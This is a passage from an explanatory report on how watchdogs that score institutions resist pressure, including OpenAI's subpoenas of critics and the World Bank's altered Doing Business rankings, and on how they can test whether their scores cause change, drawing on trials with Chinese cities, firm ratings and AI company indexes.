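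OpenAI's demands covered much more than Musk. Field (2025) reports in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the company asked the Midas Project to name all its funders and say when and how much each had given. It also asked for every document and message about OpenAI's governance and structure. Johnston later told A More Perfect Union, in an interview Landymore reported, that OpenAI also wanted to know about every congressional office and potential investor the group had spoken to. OpenAI asked Encode, which had worked on SB 53, for its communications about that bill.

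Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had subpoenaed Encode because Encode had filed a court brief opposing the restructuring. He said the other groups also seemed to oppose the restructuring and could in theory have had Musk's backing. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, OpenAI lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company wanted "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" and wanted to know whether their backers owned shares in OpenAI's competitors.

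That is a reasonable question about a watchdog, since readers should know if a rival is paying for a company's bad score. But OpenAI did not need Encode's messages about a safety law to find out whether Musk had given it money. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Field that it was "really hard" to see how the inquiry was relevant to the lawsuit. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great". Johnston denied ever taking money from Musk and said he would gladly have told OpenAI if it had asked, according to *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics*.

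The court had doubts about how much evidence OpenAI was requesting. In late August a magistrate judge blocked OpenAI's further demands for evidence about Musk's $97.4 billion offer to buy the company, according to Koenig (2025), in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*. A jury later threw out Musk's lawsuit, as PBS's *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* notes, but that does not show that the nonprofits had anything to do with Musk.

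The subpoenas were costly for small groups, even though Johnston avoided handing over everything OpenAI requested, at least at first. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so a $30,000 legal bill would have taken more than 40 percent of that. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. When Johnston tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer refused him, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

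The Midas Project kept going and made its two allegations under SB 53 the following year. Another one-person watchdog might have decided that criticising OpenAI was too risky. A new watchdog should arrange insurance and a lawyer before publishing its first accusation, because both may be harder to get afterwards.

### How World Bank staff changed their own ranking

Pressure can also come from inside the organisation that publishes the scores. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company, and governments changed laws to improve their rankings. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale investigated, for the Bank's board, changes to the report's data. It reported its findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

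In autumn 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its member countries, including China, for more capital. Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about their country's ranking, and the finished report was about to lower it from 78th to 85th. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to test adding Hong Kong's data to China's. This would have raised China to 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, rejected the idea for political reasons. The team next considered counting only the better of Beijing and Shanghai, but applying that method to other countries would have raised their rankings too.

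Finally, a few of the report's managers looked for marks they could plausibly defend changing. They altered three, and China came out 78th again. One mark concerned a law on secured loans. A manager told the investigators it was ideal because experts disagreed about the law's effect and no other country had a similar law, so no other country's score would change. Any scorecard is vulnerable to this kind of manipulation where a mark depends on judgement and applies to only one institution.

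The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered the changes. Georgieva said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (Fox Business, *World Bank cancels flagship ‘doing business’ report after investigation*).

Two years later Simeon Djankov, one of the report's founders, told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of a list of the most improved countries. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score so that it would take Jordan's place. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the report measured. Machen and colleagues warned that such contracts could look like a "pay-to-play scheme". They also pointed out a conflict unrelated to fees, which was that the Bank wanted to show that its advice worked, and a client's rise in the ranking would be good evidence.

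Employees went along with changes they knew were improper because they feared for their jobs. Some were on short-term contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States. They also had few written rules to cite if they objected. Staff said, for example, that the Bank never applied a change of method in the same year it announced it, but none of them could produce a document containing that rule.

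Staff raised their concerns in June 2020, after Djankov had left. The Bank suspended the report, then ended it in September 2021. The World Bank (2021) said that "trust in the research of the World Bank Group is vital". Machen and colleagues had recommended reforms instead, including written procedures, regular outside audits and releasing the underlying data to researchers.

They also suggested keeping rankings within the team until they were final. That could conflict with giving institutions a right of reply, because watchdogs such as Ranking Digital Rights send companies their preliminary results. A watchdog can do both by showing each company only its own marks and evidence, not its rank. It should then publish the draft and final marks side by side and explain every change, because companies' replies can raise their scores considerably, as they did in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency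 Index.

### Four common safeguards

| Safeguard | Example | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside reviewers | Seven experts grade companies for the Future of Life Institute | The Institute chooses the experts and the indicators |
| Published evidence | FIRE publishes the policies it rates | Readers can check a mark, but the watchdog still decides what to ask |
| Disclosed donors | American charities publish tax returns | The public version usually shows the total raised but not who gave it |
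| No fees from those scored | AVERI, which audits AI developers, refuses their cash | It accepts free use of their models |

Published evidence is the most useful of these, because readers can use it to find mistakes, whatever their cause. If the Bank had also published its drafts, this evidence would have made the change to China's marks much harder to hide.

A public list of the Midas Project's main donors would have answered OpenAI's legitimate question about the group's funding without a subpoena. Johnston said the company could have looked up the group's tax return, but that would have shown only that the group was small. Some donors may prefer to stay anonymous, particularly if they work for a company the watchdog criticises, so a reasonable compromise is to name everyone who gives more than a set share of the budget.

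Refusing fees is harder for an auditor than for a watchdog that reads public documents, because auditors need access to the product. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI takes no cash from the leading AI companies or their executives but accepts credits for using models from six developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Credits are less tempting than cash because they cannot pay salaries, but a company could still withdraw them after a bad report. Miles Brundage of AVERI has suggested pooled industry funding to pay for audits on a larger scale. No single company could then punish an auditor by cutting off its money, as long as the companies did not control the pool.

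### Campaigners who also keep score

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies while campaigning to change what they do. In 2023 it published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments, and it gives companies credit for endorsing its later statement against superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, its executive director, told Field that the institute's mission was "steering AI away from large-scale risks". A company that thinks those risks are exaggerated has reason to suspect that the institute will mark it down for that view.

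The published scores allow a partial test of whether the Institute's views affect the ranking. Existential Safety is the most contentious domain and the closest to the Institute's campaigns, and every company did badly in it. Averaging the other five domains leaves the nine companies in the same order, except that Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which were almost tied, might change places. The Institute's views could still influence those five domains through its choice of questions.

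Musk gave the Institute $10 million for research grants in 2015, so OpenAI had more reason to ask the Institute about him than to ask the Midas Project. But the index shows no sign of favouritism, as it gave Musk's company xAI an F and OpenAI a C.

FIRE has a different conflict, with incentives to rate colleges both harshly and generously. It supports lawsuits against restrictive speech codes, so a red light can identify a possible defendant. It also helps colleges rewrite their policies and then rates the result. Unlike the World Bank, FIRE does not charge for this help, but it has the same interest in showing that its advice works, because it can announce each new green light to donors as a success.

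FIRE's donors have included conservative foundations, and some critics see it as part of the political right. FIRE calls itself nonpartisan. In support of that, it judged many of the government's recent actions on campus speech "negative" during a Republican administration. Donors would find it hard to change a rating unnoticed, because a college's lawyer can read the policy it is based on. They could more easily influence which colleges FIRE criticises in public or which cases it takes to court.

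FIRE could answer most of these doubts by asking outside lawyers to rate a random sample of perhaps 50 colleges each year without seeing FIRE's ratings, and then publishing how often the two sets of ratings agreed.

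## Finding out whether the score caused the change

Watchdogs usually judge their influence by counting the changes that follow a score. Ranking Digital Rights found improvements at 17 of 22 companies between two editions of its index, and FIRE can cite the long decline in red-light ratings. But institutions revise their policies for many reasons, and some would have made the same changes without being scored. Attribution means showing that the score caused the change.

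Simply counting the changes that follow criticism also overstates the watchdog's influence, because institutions that already care about an issue are more likely to respond. A college president who values free speech may answer FIRE's letter promptly and rewrite the rule, but might have rewritten it without the letter.

### Subtracting the changes that would have happened anyway

Suppose a watchdog scores 100 institutions, and 20 of them revise a faulty rule within a year. In the same year, 12 of 100 similar institutions that it did not score make the same revision. The watchdog can credit its score with about 8 of the 20 revisions, but it cannot tell which ones.

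This comparison works only if the two groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If 10 institutions in each group had revised such a rule in the previous year, the gap of 8 is new. If 18 in the scored group and 10 in the other had, the gap already existed, and the score seems to have added nothing.

Chance could also explain a gap of this size. With 100 institutions in each group, the numbers are consistent with a true effect anywhere from slightly below zero to about 18 revisions. The watchdog would need groups about twice as large to be reasonably confident that its score had an effect.

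### A trial in 50 Chinese cities

The best way to get two similar groups is to draw lots. Anderson, Buntaine and colleagues did this with 50 Chinese cities in *Non-Governmental Monitoring of Local Governments Increases Compliance with Central Mandates* (2019). National rules require city governments to publish information about pollution, such as which firms have broken the limits and how officials dealt with complaints. A Chinese nonprofit, the Institute for Public and Environmental Affairs, scores cities from 0 to 100 on how well they do this. A city that fully complies with the rules gets 60 points, and can earn the other 40 by making the information timely and easy to use.

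The researchers scored all 50 cities. They and the Institute published the scores of 25, chosen at random, and sent the report to those cities' environment offices. They did not tell the other 25 that anyone was scoring them.

| Average score | Before | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cities with published scores | 39.9 | 48.8 | 53.4 |
| 25 cities with unpublished scores | 39.8 | 41.5 | 46.3 |

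Publication accounts for only about 7 points of the 13.5-point rise in the first row. The other cities rose too, by 6.5 points, probably because the central government was tightening its demands. A watchdog that ignored those cities would have credited publication with the whole rise. The first-year effect is very unlikely to be due to chance, while the second-year effect is a little less certain.

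The trial may overstate the effect on cities in general, because the researchers chose cities they expected to respond. It may also understate the effect on these 50, because the scores influenced some of the comparison group too. When one city's score appeared, unscored cities in the same province improved by almost as much as if they had been scored themselves. The same problem would arise with AI companies, because a developer that is not in an index can still read the questions and prepare for the next edition.

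The trial also shows that a better score can lead to better conduct. The index graded only what the cities published, not how clean their air was. *Transparency by Chinese cities reduces pollution violations and improves air quality* (Liu, Buntaine and colleagues, 2025) followed the same cities for several more years. In the scored cities, high-polluting firms had 37 percent fewer days with emissions violations than similar firms in the other cities, local governments carried out about 90 percent more inspections, and air pollution was 8 to 10 percent lower.

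The cities were probably responding to the governments above them rather than to the public. VoxDev's *Increasing government transparency reduced pollution violations and improved air quality in China* (2025) reports that people in the scored cities did not search online for pollution more often. All 20 city officials Anderson and colleagues interviewed said higher levels of government were telling them to disclose more. Environmental performance also affects local leaders' promotions. Higher levels of government rarely had the staff to check, so the scores gave them information they lacked. In a separate trial in Jiangsu province, a nonprofit monitored polluted urban waterways. Water quality improved when local and provincial governments received the results, but sending them to the public had no detectable effect.

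These results apply best to promises that someone powerful already wants to enforce. A public university bound by the First Amendment or an AI developer subject to California's SB 53 is in a somewhat similar position to a Chinese city. A company that has made a voluntary pledge has no superior who would act on the watchdog's report, so the trial is much weaker evidence that scoring the pledge would work.

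### Ratings that nobody assigned by lot

Most watchdogs choose institutions because they are large, famous or badly behaved, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Before the trial, the Chinese index covered cities that the government had made priorities for pollution control. Their average score rose from 31 in 2008 to 57 in 2019. But Liu and colleagues point out that these cities also had different targets and more resources from the government, so comparing them with unrated cities would not isolate the effect of the index.

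A watchdog that extends its coverage can create a better comparison, because the newly rated institutions did not ask to be rated. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred firms around the time a rating agency, KLD Research and Analytics, expanded its environmental ratings for investors. Firms that received poor ratings later reduced their toxic emissions more than firms with better ratings or no rating. The difference came mainly from firms in heavily regulated industries and firms that could still improve cheaply.

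Comparisons like this have to allow for bad years. A firm rated poorly after an unusually dirty year might have returned to normal without the rating. The fairest comparison is therefore with unrated firms that had polluted just as much. Similarly, when a watchdog reports that its lowest scorers improved the most, some of them may only have recovered from a bad year.

Unrated firms may also change because their competitors have been rated. Amanda Sharkey and Patricia Bromley found that rated firms cut their emissions further when more of their peers were rated too, according to Chicago Booth. Some unrated firms also cut theirs, but only in highly regulated industries. These firms may have expected to be rated next.

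KLD used a fixed standard, and rewriting a policy does not reduce a factory's emissions. But a company that gets a poor score for breaking its own promise can withdraw the promise. If firms respond most when they can do so cheaply, as Chatterji and Toffel found, some will withdraw their promises rather than keep them. A watchdog that counts only improvements would miss the withdrawals its score caused.

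### A ranking that covered every country at once

The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking, which the Bank ended after the scandal over altered data, left no unranked countries for comparison. But the Bank had published the underlying data for several years before it introduced a full ranking in 2006, so *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) compared 134 countries before and after the ranking began, using four measures of how hard it was to start a business. The study allowed for differences in national income, economic growth, political system and World Bank loans.

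Governments were already making it easier to start a business before 2006. The table shows how much of the apparent effect remains after allowing for that trend. The percentages, calculated from the study's results, measure immediate effects, which could grow over several years.

| Measure | Change linked to the ranking | Change after allowing for the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum capital | −10% | 0% |
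| Cost | −11% | −5% |
| Days needed | −8% | −3% |
| Number of procedures | −3.5% | −2% |

In the last column, only the results for cost and procedures pass even a lenient statistical test. The ranking may have mattered more than this suggests, because governments could have started responding to the Bank's earlier data. But without a comparison group, nobody can separate the ranking's effect from anything else that happened worldwide in 2006.

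Doshi and colleagues found better evidence of influence in which reforms governments chose. By 2015, about 50 countries had set up committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. These countries averaged 2.7 reforms a year, compared with 1.2 in the others. That difference proves little, because a government that wants to reform is more likely to set up a committee. However, each reform moved countries with committees up by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for the rest. The countries with committees seem to have chosen reforms that would improve their rank, which they would have had no reason to do without a ranking.

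The same pattern suggests that some governments were making changes to raise their scores. An earlier comparison of the rankings with business surveys found that the rankings, which were based on formal laws, were largely unrelated to what firms experienced. Some firms in low-ranked countries got construction permits faster than firms in higher-ranked countries. So the ranking could have led governments to change many written rules without making it much easier to run a business.

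Governments had not promised the Bank these reforms, but many made promises because of the ranking. Doshi and colleagues examined press statements by senior officials from 26 countries in 2016, and officials in half of those countries had publicly committed to a target rank. Indonesia's president, for example, wanted to move from 109th to 40th. A watchdog that uses a fixed standard can therefore end up with a new promise it can check. A target rank is easy to score but not very useful, since a country's rank also depends on what other countries do.

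### Who reacts to a score

A watchdog that knows who reacted to its score knows where to look for evidence of the score's effect. Doshi and colleagues tested one possible audience, investors, by asking 150 American investment professionals whether they would recommend investing in an unnamed emerging economy. All saw the same economic figures, taken from India. One group also read that the country ranked 30th in *Doing Business*, another read that it ranked 130th, and a third saw no rank.

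Investors who saw the rank of 130 were about one point less willing to recommend investing, on a seven-point scale, than those who saw no rank. The rank of 30 made almost no difference. A bad rank could therefore put investors off, while a good one would do little to attract them. This fits the suggestion that large AI companies try to avoid the bottom of a transparency index but do not compete much for the top. The effect on real investments is probably smaller, because the investors were judging an imaginary investment and had very little other information.

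Honig and Weaver (2019), in *A Race to the Top?*, studied how aid agencies responded internally to the Aid Transparency Index, in which a small British nonprofit, Publish What You Fund, ranks them on how much they disclose about their spending. They compared agencies' transparency before and after the index began to cover them, using data from 2006 to 2013, and conducted more than 150 interviews. They concluded that the index worked mainly through officials and professional staff, who learned from it, came to share its standards and did not want to look worse than their peers.

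Of these studies, this one comes closest to scoring institutions against their own promises, because many donors had agreed at a conference in Busan in 2011 to publish their aid data in a common format. Staff who wanted more openness could use the index to argue for something their agency had already accepted. But Honig and Weaver found that agencies' responses varied widely, and people who work on transparency may overestimate how much their own discussions mattered. AI developers also have more to lose from disclosure than aid agencies do, because describing their training data might help a competitor.

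### Evidence from a handful of companies

The AI Safety Index covers nine companies, far too few to divide into two groups and compare. The Foundation Model Transparency Index cites a face recognition study that compared companies that had been named and criticised with companies that had not been named, but that study covered only five companies, so one unusual company could have produced much of the difference.

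A watchdog with so few cases has to investigate each change separately. It can start by using dated copies of the text to find out when the company made the change. If the company made it before knowing about the score, the score was not the cause. For this reason, the Future of Life Institute's index cannot explain OpenAI's decision to publish its whistleblowing policy. Some companies make changes before the score is published, so the watchdog should compare the date of each change with the day the company first saw the watchdog's questions or draft results.

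The wording of a change can also help identify its cause. If a watchdog asks a company to define one obscure term and the company adds a similar definition, the score is a likely explanation. If several companies, including some that nobody scored, add the same section just before a legal deadline, the law is a better explanation. Similarly, six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If a watchdog asks for auditors in its scorecard that December and all six companies have one in January, the watchdog should not take credit.

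Internal documents can show who proposed a change and why. At a public university, a watchdog can often use a public records request to get the emails between the lawyer who rewrote a policy and the administrators who approved it. Private companies rarely release theirs, though some may come out in a lawsuit. Even dates alone can provide some evidence. Albania, for example, sought comments on a draft investor-protection law in February 2008 from the World Bank team that advised governments on *Doing Business* reforms, and the law passed a month later. This shows that the Bank was involved in the reform, but Albania might have changed the law even without the ranking.

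Interviews are most useful when the interviewer asks what prompted the change before mentioning the score. The interviewer should also speak to people at institutions without a published score. Anderson and colleagues interviewed ten officials in Chinese cities with a published score and ten in cities without one. Three in the scored cities said they had used the report to improve their disclosure, and none in the other cities did. Only five of the ten in the scored cities had heard of the index. An official's not knowing about a score is weak evidence that it had no effect, because a colleague or superior may have acted on it.

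An institution may also acknowledge the score in public. Doshi and colleagues quote an Indonesian minister who said that the ministry had issued a regulation in response to the *Doing Business* survey. This is strong evidence, though a government or company may credit a watchdog to please it. Denials are harder to interpret, since few institutions like to admit that a critic made them act. When someone denies a watchdog's influence but describes acting on its notice, as Southwest Minnesota State's dean did with FIRE, the description is better evidence than the denial.

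### Predictions and small experiments

Before it publishes a score, a watchdog can also record what it expects to happen. This prevents it from searching through a company's later changes and claiming credit for any that resemble its advice.

Suppose a watchdog plans to publish a scorecard recommending ten changes to a company. Before publication, it asks outside forecasters how likely the company is to make each change within a year, without telling them about the scorecard. If they give each change a 20 percent chance, they expect about two changes. If the company then makes six, the scorecard becomes a more plausible explanation for the difference. But a new head of policy could have pushed through all six, so the watchdog still has to investigate why the company made them. It should also ask the forecasters about changes it does not plan to recommend. If the company makes many more of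 those than they expected, they may have underestimated the recommended changes too.

A watchdog that scores only nine companies could still run a small experiment by randomly selecting gaps in their policies to publicise, instead of randomly selecting companies. Suppose its researchers find 80 minor gaps. They publicise 40, chosen at random, and keep the other 40 on a dated private list for six months. If the companies fix 14 of the publicised gaps and 4 of the others, publicity probably caused about ten of the fixes.

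This estimate could be too low or too high. A lawyer who opens a policy to fix one clause may tidy up the rest, which would hide some of the effect. Staff may also fix the publicised gaps instead of others they had planned to fix, which would exaggerate it. The watchdog should not delay publicising a serious danger for the sake of an experiment, so this method suits minor faults, such as undefined terms and missing dates.

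FIRE covers enough colleges to run a randomized trial on whole institutions. Each year it could shortlist 24 colleges with similar faults, randomly choose 12 to feature as its Speech Code of the Month, and compare how many in each group revised their policies. One year would produce too few results to show much, but after five years there would be 60 colleges in each group. The trial would also give FIRE a success rate, which its announcements of individual victories cannot provide.

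### A protocol for watchdogs

A small watchdog could follow these steps without hiring a statistician:

1. **Save the starting point.** Before sending any questions, keep dated copies of each policy and list the exact changes the scorecard will request.
2. **List the rival causes.** Beside each requested change, note any law, deadline, lawsuit or company announcement that could produce it anyway.
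3. **Record predictions.** Write down which changes the score should cause and by when, and lodge the list with a public registry or another outside party. Anderson and colleagues registered their plans in this way before assigning cities to the two groups.
4. **Keep a comparison.** Score some similar institutions, or some minor faults, without publishing the results at first. Choose them by lot if possible.
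5. **Check everything on a fixed date.** After a year, ask someone who does not know which results were published to compare the old and new texts. That person should record retreats as well as improvements.
6. **Ask about the cause.** Put the same open question to every institution that changed a policy, including those in the comparison group, and request any documents that show when work on the change began.
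7. **Publish the failures too.** Report how many requested changes did not happen, and label each one that did "documented influence", "probable influence" or "cause unknown".

The comparison takes the most work. Anderson and colleagues spent about one person-week scoring each city, so the 25 unpublished scores took roughly half a year of one person's work for every round. A watchdog that lacks the resources for this can still follow the other steps, but it should claim that its score caused a change only if it has supporting documents or a credible acknowledgement from the institution. Otherwise, it should say that the change followed the score.
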